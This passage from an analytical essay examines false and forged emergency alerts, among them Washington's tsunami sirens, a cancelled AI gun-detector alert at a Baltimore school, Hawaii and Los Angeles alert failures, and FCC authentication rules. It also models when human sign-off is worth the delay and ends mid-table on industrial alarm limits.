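An earthquake struck off the Aleutian Islands at 7:08 p.m. Pacific time on 29 November 2026. Six minutes later, the National Tsunami Warning Center issued a bulletin placing part of Alaska under a tsunami warning. Washington was not in the warning area, but the bulletin stated that the danger to other US and Canadian Pacific coasts was still under evaluation. Staff at Washington's state centre then set off all 121 sirens on the inner and outer coast. The state's rules call for sirens only when Washington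 is under a warning, unless a local authority requests them at a lower alert level.

A state spokesperson told OPB that staff with "the absolute best intentions" had activated the sirens before they fully understood the warning. The state is still reviewing whether they followed the two-person procedure. If they did, two people read the same bulletin and made the same mistake, which would be more worrying for anyone who relies on a second person's approval than if staff had skipped the procedure under pressure.

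The sirens sent residents onto the roads at night. A resident of Ocean Shores told KIRO 7 that she had heard of people driving the wrong way and fighting over places in the queue, and OPB reported minor collisions in Ilwaco. The emergency dispatch centre in Grays Harbor County received more than 900 calls within 90 minutes. County officials could not explain the sirens, because the state's procedure is to sound them before telling local agencies. In Clallam County, emergency staff learned of the activation when they heard the sirens. The sheriff's office there posted an all-clear at 8:23 p.m., more than an hour after the bulletin.

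According to Nutting's *When the Sirens Are Not a Test* (2026), a tsunami from Alaska would take about three and a half hours or more to arrive, so staff had time to phone the tsunami centre. But the procedure puts speed first for every tsunami warning, however far away the earthquake was.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI system that searches camera images for guns flagged a student holding a crumpled bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's security department reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it. The principal had also received the alert and, not realising that it had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed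 the student and searched him before they found out about the bag.

The reviewers in this case did their job: they looked at the image, rejected the detector's alert and said so in time. Their decision failed because the alert had reached the principal by one route, and the cancellation did not stop her from passing it on by another. Omnilert, which makes the detector, said that the system had worked as intended by prompting rapid human verification. That fairly describes the detector and the reviewers, but the student's safety depended on every step from the alert to the response.

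Of the four degrees of human involvement, the school's arrangement was closer to "a machine sends and a person can cancel" than to sign-off. Had the software shown the image only to the reviewers until they approved it, the principal would have had nothing to report, but she would also have been warned later about a real gun. A change with less of a drawback would be to make the call to police depend on the reviewers' current decision, so that an officer about to ring the precinct first sees "cancelled: no weapon".

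### When a check is worth the delay

The sending threshold from the discussion of false alarms can be extended to compare automatic sending with human sign-off. As before, *p* is the probability that the threat is real and *B* is the benefit of a true alert. Here *C* is the whole cost of a false one, including lost trust. Three more quantities describe the review:

- *r* is the share of false alerts that the reviewer stops.
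- *m* is the share of true alerts that the reviewer wrongly blocks.
- *d* is the share of a true alert's benefit that people lose because of the delay.

Without a review, an alert is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. With one, only a share (1 − *m*) of true alerts gets through, each keeping a share (1 − *d*) of its benefit, while a share (1 − *r*) of false alerts still does harm. The average value becomes

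*p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)*B* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C*.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that sign-off pays when

(1 − *p*)*rC* > *pB*(*d* + *m* − *dm*).

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost to delay and wrong refusals. With the illustrative values *p* = 0.3, *B* = 50, *C* = 10, *r* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.01, the left side is 6.3 for every hazard, while the right side depends on *d*.

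Nutting says a tsunami from the fault just off Washington's coast might arrive in 10 to 20 minutes. If a check takes five minutes and an alert loses value in proportion to the time used up, *d* is about 0.02 for a distant tsunami and between 0.25 and 0.5 for a local one. It is 1 for an earthquake alert, which is worthless after five minutes.

| Hazard | *d* | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Does sign-off pay? |
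|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant tsunami | 0.02 | 6.3 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Local tsunami, 20 minutes away | 0.25 | 6.3 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Local tsunami, 10 minutes away | 0.5 | 6.3 | 7.6 | No |
| Earthquake | 1 | 6.3 | 15 | No |

With these values, sign-off does more harm than good once delay removes more than about 41 per cent of the benefit. The real limit for a local tsunami could be much lower, because someone who needs nine of the ten minutes to walk uphill gets no benefit from an alert that comes five minutes late. Nutting advises people in that situation to leave as soon as the shaking stops, without waiting for an official alert.

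Careless review affects the results in the middle of the table more than those at the top. If the reviewer stops only 30 per cent of false alerts, the harm prevented falls to 2.1, so sign-off would still be worthwhile for the distant tsunami but no longer for the local one 20 minutes away. A check made under time pressure has to be both fast and good, though a mediocre one can be worthwhile when there is plenty of time.

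Better detection also weakens the case for sign-off. If 90 per cent of the alerts awaiting approval were true, and everything else stayed the same, the reviewer would prevent harm of only 0.9 but cause harm of 1.3 through delay and wrong refusals, even for the distant tsunami. A higher *C* would reverse that result. Evacuating a whole coast can kill people on the roads, so officials have reason to keep requiring sign-off for such orders long after they have dropped it for instructions to get under a table.

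In both US errors, a check would have taken little of the available time. In Hawaii, giving a colleague ten seconds to read the screen would have used about 1 per cent of a 15-minute warning. In Washington, a five-minute check would have used about 2 per cent of the time available.

### What an approver needs

The formula takes *r* as given, but *r* depends on how the approver works. Someone who sees only the proposed message has no basis for refusing it. Hawaii's other warning officers could have contradicted their colleague because they had heard the whole recording. The two people expected to read the bulletin at the Washington centre had the same text, so its wording could mislead both, just as one communications fault produced false readings from three Nevada seismometers. Calling the tsunami centre, or having a second officer read the list of warned areas before hearing a colleague's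 interpretation, would make a shared mistake less likely.

Experiments on automation bias suggest that people check a machine's output least when checking is hard and the machine is usually right. An official faces this problem when approving an evacuation order that software drafted from its own forecast. The official needs at least one source that the software did not process, such as a camera feed or a report from a fire crew.

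An approver can check a warning properly only if the hazard leaves enough time and the approver is free to use it. Hawaii's missile checklist carried a note about the urgency of sending the message, and Washington's procedure makes activation the centre's top priority. Staff under such instructions may feel they need an excuse to pause. A rule could instead set a minimum check for each hazard. For a distant earthquake, for example, it could require one officer to read the warned area aloud and another to find it on a map before anyone sounds the sirens.

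Authority to refuse does little unless the refusal binds the people who act. The reviewers at Kenwood could cancel the alert in the software, but they had no way to cancel the principal's phone call. Rank can cause a similar failure even among people in the same room, if a junior officer has to veto a supervisor. Oliveira's proposal to require a supervisor's password is safer because the supervisor checks the junior officer, although a supervisor who types the password forty times a month for tests may stop reading what it approves.

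Approvers get too little practice to learn from experience, because real orders are rare. According to DHS OIG, US authorities sent just over 36,000 alerts through the federal gateway between April 2012 and mid-January 2018. Weather accounted for 96 per cent and child abductions for 2 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent, about 720 messages, included evacuation orders and warnings of hazardous materials. There were 1,030 alerting authorities in February 2018, so on average each had sent fewer than one of these messages in almost six years.

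Drills have to give officers practice they don't get on the job, including practice at refusing alerts. All 26 of Hawaii's practice runs ended with sending the alert. Planting false alerts in drills would also let an agency estimate *r*, although it would need many of them. If an officer stops nine out of ten planted false alerts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to almost 100 per cent. The FCC recommended running such exercises in a closed test environment, which would have kept the Hawaii drill off the public's phones.

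### Two-person approval and its critics

The FCC's final report recommended that more than one credentialed person check the content of any alert that affects a large share of the population, according to the summary in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). Hawaii had already adopted a two-person rule for both tests and real missile alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The check takes seconds when both people are in the room and directly addresses the case where one person has misheard.

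Requiring a second officer's sign-off also takes more staff. Oliveira found four vacant posts at the Hawaii warning centre. If the second officer is out of the room when a real missile is coming, a strict rule blocks a true alert, which raises *m*. An agency can reduce that risk by keeping a reserve approver on call, or by letting one officer send the alert alone if the second doesn't answer within a set number of seconds, in which case the second officer can cancel an alert but no longer has to approve it.

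Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee automated decisions. Green argues from the evidence that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the human overseer when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and to open that justification to public review.

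Much of the evidence in this field supports Green. Students who had a second student as co-pilot followed wrong directives about as often as those who worked alone, and doctors with 20 hours of AI training still accepted planted errors. But those people were judging a machine's advice while busy with something else or without an easy way to verify it, whereas Hawaii's warning officers would have been checking a colleague against a recording they had just heard. Two-person approval can work well for the officers' task and badly for the students' and doctors', so a good record in missile-warning rooms would not justify using it to make an unreliable AI system acceptable. Green's demand for evidence suits both cases, since it amounts to measuring *r* before relying on it.

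In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, while the system's reputation survives. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447.

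The Hawaii case fits her account only in part. The state dismissed the officer who sent the alert, and its report emphasizes his record, including two earlier occasions when he confused drills with real events. He controlled the decision, and his colleagues heard the same recording without being misled. But his managers had known of those problems for years and still left him able to send a missile alert to the whole state on his own, with software that did not distinguish a test from a real alert. The head of the agency also resigned, so the blame did not fall only on the officer.

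Elish's argument applies more strongly to an approver who signs off on a machine's output. An official with 30 seconds to approve an evacuation order, and no evidence except the software's own map, would be formally responsible for a mistake they could not detect. A second approver with the same evidence could not detect it either, and the agency could then blame both of them.

### What the law requires

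The European Union's AI Act (2024) has the most detailed general rules on this subject. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
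- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that an organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These provisions cover several of the conditions for a useful approver, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

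The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities among them, or dispatch police, firefighters or medical help. It also includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. The entry concerns requests for help from the public and does not expressly mention instructions from an authority to the public, so software that only drafts evacuation notices may fall outside it.

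A dispatch system could comply with Article 14 without a person approving each output if a trained person watches and can stop it, provided that this oversight is effective and suits the level of risk. The delay calculation supports that flexibility for a system that sends ambulances to heart attacks. The article is stricter about AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Requiring separate confirmation rules out the shared reading that may have failed in Washington.

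The text that legislators adopted in 2024 applies these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. The 2026 date holds unless an amendment postponing the duties is in force.

The FCC's proposals after the Hawaii alert were recommendations, so US alerting authorities could still let one person send an alert. In 2018, DHS OIG found that FEMA did not require alerting software to let users preview or cancel a message, although FEMA had recommended both functions to vendors in 2015. After the inspection, FEMA agreed to write requirements for critical functions and training into its agreements with alerting authorities. A group of senators proposed making the federal government solely responsible for missile alerts. This would put the decision closer to the military sensors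 that detect a launch, but someone, or some rule, would still have to tell a drill from an attack.

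## How a recipient can know that an instruction is genuine

A two-person rule can stop only the alerts that pass through those two people. Someone who breaks into a television station's equipment can broadcast an evacuation order without going through any alerting authority. To know whether an instruction is genuine, a recipient therefore has to establish whether the named sender sent it, whether that sender was entitled to send it, and whether what it says is true.

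| Message | Did the named sender send it? | Was the sender entitled to? | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii's missile alert of 2018 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hoax alert from hackers | No | No | No |
| A sheriff orders people in the next county to flee a real fire | Yes | No | Yes |
| A prankster signs the sheriff's name to a warning about a dam that happens to be failing | No | No | Yes |

Authentication, which means checking that a message comes from the sender it names, answers the first question but doesn't help with the third. It helps with the second when only bodies entitled to issue instructions can get the credentials to prove who they are, as when FEMA approves each alerting authority. In the United States, that entitlement belongs to public bodies. The trade association for radio and television stations argued in *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (2025)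 that government agencies should remain the only ones allowed to issue Emergency Alert System (EAS) alerts.

### How a digital signature works

The usual way to authenticate a message between machines is a digital signature, a number that the sender computes from the message using a secret key. It works in four steps:

1. The sender's software reduces the message to a short number called a hash. Changing a single letter almost certainly changes the hash.
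2. The software transforms the hash with a private key that only the sender has. The result is the signature, which travels with the message.
3. The receiver uses the sender's public key, which anyone may have, to turn the signature back into the hash.
4. The receiver's software computes the hash of the message as it arrived and compares the two.

In a simplified example, the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and an evacuation order has the hash 5. The sender raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. The receiver raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5, which matches the order's hash. If somebody changes "north" to "south" in transit and the new text has the hash 8, the signature still gives 5, so the receiver rejects the order. A forger could work out this private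 key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to factor.

The receiver also has to know whose public key it has. A trusted organisation therefore issues a digital certificate that ties the key to a named body. Certificates typically expire after a year, and the issuer can revoke one early if someone steals the private key.

Stolen keys are the main weakness of a system with many legitimate senders. More than 2,000 authorities now send alerts through IPAWS, the federal gateway, according to the FCC. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of having its key stolen in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. An alert signed with a stolen key would pass every check until someone revoked the key.

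### Where a US alert loses its signature

Two digital signatures protect an IPAWS alert on its way to a broadcaster. The IPAWS gateway requires the alerting authority's signature and keeps the public keys of all the authorities. The gateway then adds its own signature, which the broadcaster's EAS device checks with the gateway's public key when it receives the alert over the internet. This check tells the station that IPAWS issued the alert, but the station relies on IPAWS to have checked the county or state that sent it.

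FCC rules require stations to reject an alert with an invalid signature but allow them to broadcast one with no signature, so a forger has a better chance of getting a false alert broadcast by omitting the signature than by faking it. The FCC kept this exception in 2018 because many state and local authorities did not yet use IPAWS or sign their alerts.

The signature is lost when one station relays the alert to the next, because the audio tones they use have no room for proof of who sent them. A station that relies on the tones is trusting its neighbour's equipment, and that neighbour may have relied on another station's. The National Weather Service, which originates the vast majority of EAS alerts, also sends them over weather radio as unsigned tones.

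### Hijacked broadcasts

In February 2013, television viewers in several states saw what looked like a real emergency alert announcing that the dead were "rising from their graves". Carr (2026) explains in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that the attackers had reached alerting equipment protected only by the manufacturer's default passwords. In a later attack, intruders used internet-connected Emergency Alert System equipment to send cable subscribers a false alert about a "radiological hazard", which was more dangerous than the 2013 message because people could believe it.

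Attackers took over the equipment of several US radio stations in 2025, including a sports station in Houston and a public radio affiliate in Richmond. They broadcast Emergency Alert System tones, promotional material and a song containing racial slurs. According to the FCC, they got in through badly secured equipment that stations could operate remotely, and successful attacks continued into 2026.

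Signatures would probably not have prevented the 2025 attacks, because the intruders put their own audio into the programme on its way to the transmitter, beyond the point where a station checks incoming alerts. Stopping that kind of attack depends on passwords and firewalls. But an intruder who broadcasts convincing tones may also trigger other stations that are listening for them, and those stations could detect a missing signature.

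### What the FCC now requires

On 25 June 2026 the FCC adopted an order, numbered FCC 26-38, that combines binding rules with proposals for later ones. The rules took effect on 29 September 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). They apply to radio and television stations, cable systems and others that must take part in the EAS, and they cover three kinds of equipment: EAS devices, the links that carry a programme from studio to transmitter, and anything operated remotely that can insert content into the programme. Each participant must now:

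- replace default passwords before using the equipment, with new ones of at least 15 characters that contain no dictionary words and serve no other account, or use another login method that is secure enough;
- promptly test and install the manufacturer's security updates;
- use a firewall or a separate network so that only authorised people and devices can manage the equipment remotely.

Many stations had not taken these basic precautions. In a nationwide test in 2023, about 23 per cent of EAS units were running outdated software or were too old to receive regular updates. REC Networks, which advises small broadcasters, had earlier found 730 servers where anyone on the internet could reach the password screen of one manufacturer's EAS device.

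The FCC estimates that the rules would cost no more than $26 million a year. It multiplied 25,800 participants by ten hours' work at $65 an hour, then added 7 per cent for wage growth and 46 per cent for benefits, which comes to about $1,015 each. Actual costs would vary widely, since a large network may already do what the rules require, while a village station has to hire someone to install a firewall. The FCC also calculates that the rules would pay for themselves by preventing a disruption of just 0.00009 per cent of the US economy. The division is correct, but it isn't evidence that the rules will prevent even that much disruption.

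Broadcasters had objected when the FCC first proposed a much broader version of the rule in 2022. NAB wanted officials to contact the stations known to have outdated equipment instead of burdening more than 27,000 participants. Native Public Media, which represents Native American stations, told the FCC that its members lacked the resources and expertise to comply. The FCC replied that it had urged stations to take these steps in 2020, 2022 and 2025, and that attackers had kept succeeding. It also refused to exempt small stations, since they are attractive targets and can pass a false alert to others. An exemption is hard to defend while stations relay unsigned tones, because a careless station also puts its neighbours' audiences at risk.

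The FCC dropped much of the 2022 plan, including the requirement to write and certify a cybersecurity plan, which National Public Radio thought would cost at least ten times the official estimate. It also decided not to make stations report break-ins, because another federal agency is preparing its own reporting rules. Until those rules are in place, the FCC will find it harder to tell whether its password and firewall requirements are working.

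Most of the industry accepted the slimmer version of the rules, but some smaller stations were less satisfied. NAB (2026) called the rules "reasonable safeguards" on the day the FCC adopted them. Colorado Broadcasters Association's *Complying with New FCC EAS Cybersecurity Rules* (2026) warned that compliance could be complex and costly for some, and Mishkind reported complaints in a trade newsletter that many small stations have no real IT staff.

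### What the FCC has only proposed

The same document proposes authentication but does not yet require it. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) described the proposal as "requiring the authentication of all alerts before they are transmitted", but the detailed text firmly proposes this only for alerts that reach stations over the internet in the CAP format. Stations would have to reject those alerts unless they carried a valid signature. For the audio tones, the FCC only asks whether signatures are feasible and what they would cost. *Wireless Emergency Alerts; The Emergency Alert System* (Federal Register, 2026) explains that the proposal goes beyond passwords because good security at the stations cannot stop a foreign adversary from originating a false alert.

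The internet half of the proposal looks fairly easy. EAS devices already have to check the signatures they receive, so the main change is to stop accepting alerts without one. But a station might then reject a real alert because of an expired certificate or a software fault. In the 2023 nationwide test, only 23 of 20,682 participants, or about one in 900, reported a problem with the signature. That is reassuring about IPAWS, but the test used one message from one gateway, so it is weak evidence about state and local systems that bypass IPAWS. Those systems may not sign their alerts at all, and the new rule would block any unsigned alerts they send.

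Signing the tones is much harder. An expert group that advised the FCC in 2018 calculated that a signature of ordinary length would add 8.6 seconds to the tones if stations sent it twice to guard against errors. Each station would add its own delay, so an alert that passed through four stations could arrive 34 seconds late. Sage, which makes EAS equipment, told the FCC that every station and every alerting authority would need its own signing key for the system to keep its present abilities. Equipment would need regular internet access to collect renewed certificates, yet the FCC keeps the old relay largely because it works when the internet fails. A signature that covered only the coded tones might also leave the spoken message open to tampering.

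*Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (2026), filed in August, supported signatures for internet alerts, with a phased introduction and clear federal guidance on issuing and revoking keys. It also suggested that when a signature fails, the device should notify the station's staff, not just discard the alert. This is a sensible request, since staff who weren't notified couldn't tell a rejected real alert from no alert at all. The broadcasters were wary of signing the tones, which could require new equipment and would achieve little while the Weather Service sends its alerts unsigned.

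The AWARN Alliance, a group that promotes advanced emergency alerts on television, took the opposite view. Winslow (2026) reports in *AWARN Alliance Addresses 3.0, Authentication, Geotargeting, Symbology In FCC Filing* that the group argued officials' warnings need authentication whatever route they take, including the audio relay. A message that starts as tones may end up in other services that add maps or instructions, and a forgery would look more official at each step.

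AWARN is right about the principle, but NAB's point about the Weather Service should determine which changes come first. If stations rejected unsigned tones tomorrow, they would reject most real warnings. As a partial remedy, a station that receives an evacuation order as tones could check IPAWS for a signed copy, and accept the tones alone only when its internet connection is down. This would not cover weather alerts until the Weather Service signed them, but it would protect evacuation orders, which are rarer.

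Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026 and replies on 29 September (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Comment and Reply Comment Dates*, 2026). NAB, state broadcasters' associations and Sage discussed authentication, among other subjects, in their replies, according to Radio Ink's *Broadcasters, Sage Urge FCC To Keep Software EAS Voluntary* (2026). A nationwide EAS test on 17 November ran without serious trouble (Langan, *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups*, 2026). Such tests show that stations can relay a real message but don't check whether they would reject a false one. News coverage from October onwards does not appear to include an FCC decision on authentication.

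### What a phone owner can judge

All these signatures pass between machines. Ruth, who receives a phone alert that the Pine Creek dam is failing, has no signature to inspect. She can go by the alert tone, the screen layout and the words "Marlow County Sheriff". The tone is easy to record, as the radio hijackers showed with the broadcast version, and anyone can type a sender's name.

Researchers have shown that phone alerts can be forged. In 2022 the FCC proposed that carriers take steps to ensure that phones display only valid alerts. No commenter supported the proposal, and carriers argued that an international standards body should deal with the problem. That body published a study of possible solutions in 2023 but has not yet turned them into a standard. The FCC dropped the proposal in 2026. It left phones out of its new security rules because it knows of no successful attack on the US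 system. That is a fair reason to secure radio stations first but a weaker reason to leave phones out, because a single convincing forgery could do a great deal of harm.

The 2022 idea was good in principle because the phone's owner would not have had to decide whether an alert was genuine. A phone that blocks invalid alerts protects even someone who has never heard of signatures. A "verified" badge would protect only people who notice, while a siren is sounding, that it is missing, and others might take its presence to mean that the dam really is failing.

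Lindell and Perry note that an extremely credible source might obtain immediate compliance, which makes the name of such a source very useful to an impostor. For example, when a sheriff's office earns its county's trust, its own alerts become more effective, but so do alerts forged in its name. Research on source credibility examines how people respond to whoever they believe sent a message. It doesn't show that they can tell whether the sender's name is real.

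### Cloned voices and machine-written messages

In an urgent impersonation scam, a caller seeking money poses as a relative, a bank or an employer, describes an emergency and demands immediate action, often giving a reason not to tell anyone else. Software can now copy a person's voice from a short recording, so the target may hear what sounds like their daughter asking for bail.

Most people cannot reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, played recordings of real and cloned voices to volunteers. The volunteers judged a clone to be the same person as the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. They were listening calmly for signs of a fake, so a frightened parent on a bad line could well do worse. On the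 other hand, a parent knows a daughter's voice and habits much better than a volunteer knows a stranger's.

For a 2025 investigation, Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding used AI chatbots to write scam emails and sent them to 108 older volunteers. About 11 per cent clicked on a link. Fewer would presumably have sent money, but a sender who can produce thousands of such messages in an afternoon needs only a small share of recipients to comply. Recipients also can no longer rely much on awkward spelling to recognise fraud.

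### Checking by a second route

A recipient can check a suspicious call by hanging up and calling the person the caller claimed to be, on a number already in the phone book. This works even if the recipient can't spot a fake. An impostor controls the incoming call, including the voice and perhaps the number on the screen, but would also have to control the line the recipient chose in order to pass the check. A number supplied in the suspicious message is useless because it leads back to whoever sent it.

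Invented figures show how much stronger this test is than listening carefully. Suppose that half of all urgent calls of this kind are fake, and that a listener accepts 90 per cent of real voices but also 40 per cent of clones. A voice that passes is then genuine with a probability of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%.

Now suppose that the recipient calls back. The daughter answers and confirms the emergency in 80 per cent of the genuine cases. In the fake ones, somebody confirms it only 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because a thief has her phone. A confirmed emergency is genuine with a probability of

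0.8 / (0.8 + 0.01) ≈ 99%.

If a parent calls a daughter back to check an urgent request and she doesn't answer, the parent still can't tell whether the request is genuine, because the daughter may be in trouble or at the cinema. Scammers can exploit this by claiming that her phone is broken. A family can prepare by agreeing on a password in advance. Asking for the password takes a few seconds and works on the original call, provided nobody has posted it online.

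For public alerts, the second route must lead to a source the forger has not compromised and handle everyone using it at once. During Washington's false tsunami alarm, a county received hundreds of calls, but its own officials could not explain the sirens. An official web page listing every alert in force would serve far more people, provided it drew on the authority's own records rather than the broadcasts people were trying to check. The page could confirm that the state had sent an alert, but in Hawaii, where the state itself sent a false alert, that confirmation would have made the alert more convincing.

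Like other milling, a call takes time, and an earthquake warning leaves none for it. With a slower hazard, people can often check and act at the same time. Ruth can walk uphill while she rings the sheriff's office, and turn back if the alert proves false. Transferring money, unlocking a door for a stranger or abandoning a patient is much harder to undo, so an instruction to do any of these needs confirmation first, however urgent it sounds. A sender can help by asking for a reversible step at once and leaving the step that is harder to undo until people have had time to check.

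## Limits on the number, reach and duration of alerts

An authorised alert about a real fire can be irrelevant to almost everyone who receives it. At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, two days after wildfires broke out around Los Angeles, county staff sent a phone warning about the Kenneth Fire in West Hills. According to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), the county meant it only for people in West Hills, Calabasas and Agoura Hills. It reached nearly 10 million residents and some people in neighbouring counties.

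### The Los Angeles alerts of January 2025

The message announced an evacuation warning "in your area" without naming the area. It was easy to believe because other fires had killed at least 13 people and damaged or destroyed more than 12,000 buildings by that Saturday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After faulty cell alerts during fire emergency, L.A. County overhauls its system* (2025). Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later.

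Phones kept receiving erroneous evacuation warnings through Thursday night and Friday. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro mention reports of 11 repeats in *False alerts — like the one sent during the Greater Los Angeles wildfires*. The alerts did not reach everyone. ArcaMax describes a mother and daughter in the same home, only one of whom got an alert. According to L.A. TACO's *'This Is Not Human Driven,' Officials Investigate Cause of Erroneous Evacuation Warnings* (2025), the editor of a local news site received his in the small hours, about 20 minutes after his wife. He stayed up for an hour, checked whether the neighbours were awake and went back to sleep.

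County staff were as puzzled as the public. One coordinator texted a colleague, "We didn't send anything out. Promise" (Kofsky, 2025, *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*). The county had no active alerts left to cancel and wrote to a general FCC mailbox for help.

Los Angeles County (2025) published an explanation the next day and gave a fuller one in an April letter to Congress. Robert Garcia, a local congressman, questioned the county, two federal agencies and Genasys, which supplies the alerting software. His office, not a committee, produced the resulting report, *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025). Genasys then published a reply, and the FCC provided a further clue in 2026.

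| Source | Why the first alert went to everyone | Why phones kept sounding |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County, January 2025 | It left the operations centre correctly targeted and went wrong afterwards | Probably fire damage to cell towers |
| Los Angeles County, April 2025 | Genasys traced the error to one version of its user interface but could not reproduce it | Equipment regained power and sent out stored messages |
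| Congressman Robert Garcia's office, May 2025 | The target area never reached the federal gateway, and the software did not warn the operator | Network overload, a lack of unique identifiers and long alert durations, not fallen towers |
| Genasys, in reply | A network disruption, not a software failure | No explanation |
| FCC, June 2026 | No explanation | One carrier's identifiers differ between generations of its network, a possible cause of some repeats |

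Garcia and Genasys agree that the target area was lost on its way to the gateway. They describe the failure differently, and Garcia's description is more useful. Networks often fail in disasters, and the software let an alert with no target area go to the whole county. If the software had blocked the alert, the same disruption would have caused only a delay. However, the network disruption is Genasys's own explanation. Garcia's report had suggested that the county's independent review of its fire alerts look into the incident, but KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* says the review left it out.

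The repeated alerts probably had a separate cause. Some carried messages from other alerting authorities, which makes the county's software a less likely cause. One wave came almost exactly 12 hours after the first alert. Towers regaining power at irregular times would be unlikely to produce that interval, though one such instance is weak evidence.

The software had also shown the opposite fault on 7 January, when staff selected several zones but the alert went to only one. They had to send a separate alert for each zone. Nobody has shown that the two faults were related.

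### The UAE's false missile alerts

On 26 June 2026, phones in Abu Dhabi and Dubai displayed a missile warning that told people to seek shelter. Minutes later the authorities sent an all-clear, and then a third message asking people to disregard the warning, according to Mishra's *UAE Says Technical Glitch Triggered False Missile Warning, Apologises For Emergency Alert*. The all-clear wrongly implied that a real threat had passed.

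The national emergency authority apologised and blamed a technical fault in its early warning system, as Lacsina reports in *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction*. The authority did not say what the fault was, so outsiders cannot tell whether a better detector, a check before sending or some other safeguard would have stopped the alert.

### What a rate limit can and cannot do

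A rate limit is a cap on how many messages a sender can issue in a given time. It limits the damage from a faulty or hijacked sender even if nobody yet knows what has gone wrong. Suppose that a sender issues *k* alerts an hour to *A* people each time, and that *h* hours pass before somebody stops it. The number of false alerts that people receive is

*k* × *h* × *A*.

A hijacker who sends an alert to 10 million people every five minutes for three hours delivers 360 million messages. A cap of two alerts an hour and 100,000 people per alert reduces the total to 600,000. The cap works even if the hijacker has stolen a valid signing key.

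A rate limit does not stop the first message, which did much of the harm in Los Angeles. To stop repeats, the limit must apply after the point where the fault arises. The Los Angeles repeats began somewhere beyond the county's control, so a cap on what the county could send would not have reduced them.

The main danger is that a limit blocks a true alert. Wildfire alerts tend to come close together. Los Angeles County sent dozens of phone alerts during the January fires, so a limit of three a day would have blocked true warnings in the worst week. Designers could easily miss this danger if they assumed that alerts come independently of one another. For a hypothetical county that sends one alert every 20 days on average, they would calculate that the same limit blocks a true alert only about once in 11,000 years.

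The Eaton Fire in Altadena shows how dangerous a missing alert can be. By 12:07 a.m. on 8 January, officials had ordered dozens of neighbourhoods to evacuate, all of them east of one avenue. Keller, Lauer and colleagues (2025), in *Flawed emergency alert systems meant to warn residents lagged*, report that neighbourhoods to the west, where all 17 confirmed deaths occurred, had received no warning or order by then. Officials extended the orders to more of Altadena just before 3:30 a.m. No rate limit caused that delay, but a system that had used up its quota on the eastern neighbourhoods would have blocked the later orders.

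A limit is safer if it delays further alerts rather than blocking them. Once a county passes the limit, each further alert could need a second person's approval. The system could also count alerts per neighbourhood, so that a warning for a new area doesn't use up another area's allowance. Corrections should be exempt, because otherwise a false alert that used up the limit would block its own correction. A hijacker could use this exemption to cancel true alerts, so it should cover only messages that refer to a specific earlier alert, and a second person should confirm them when there is time.

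### Alarm limits in industry

Refineries and power stations have long had more alarms than an operator can handle. Two widely used references set targets for alarms. One is Publication 191, *Alarm Systems*, from EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment; its fourth edition appeared in 2024. The other is ISA 18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation.

Emerson, which sells control systems, gives typical targets based on such publications. An operator should receive fewer than 288 alarms a day, or one to two every ten minutes, and fewer than 1 per cent of ten-minute periods should have more than ten alarms. About 80 per cent of alarms should be low priority and only about 5 per cent high priority, because an operator can't put urgent problems first if most alarms are marked urgent.

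Real plants have often been far above these levels. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares typical loads with EEMUA's recommendations at the time.

| | EEMUA recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
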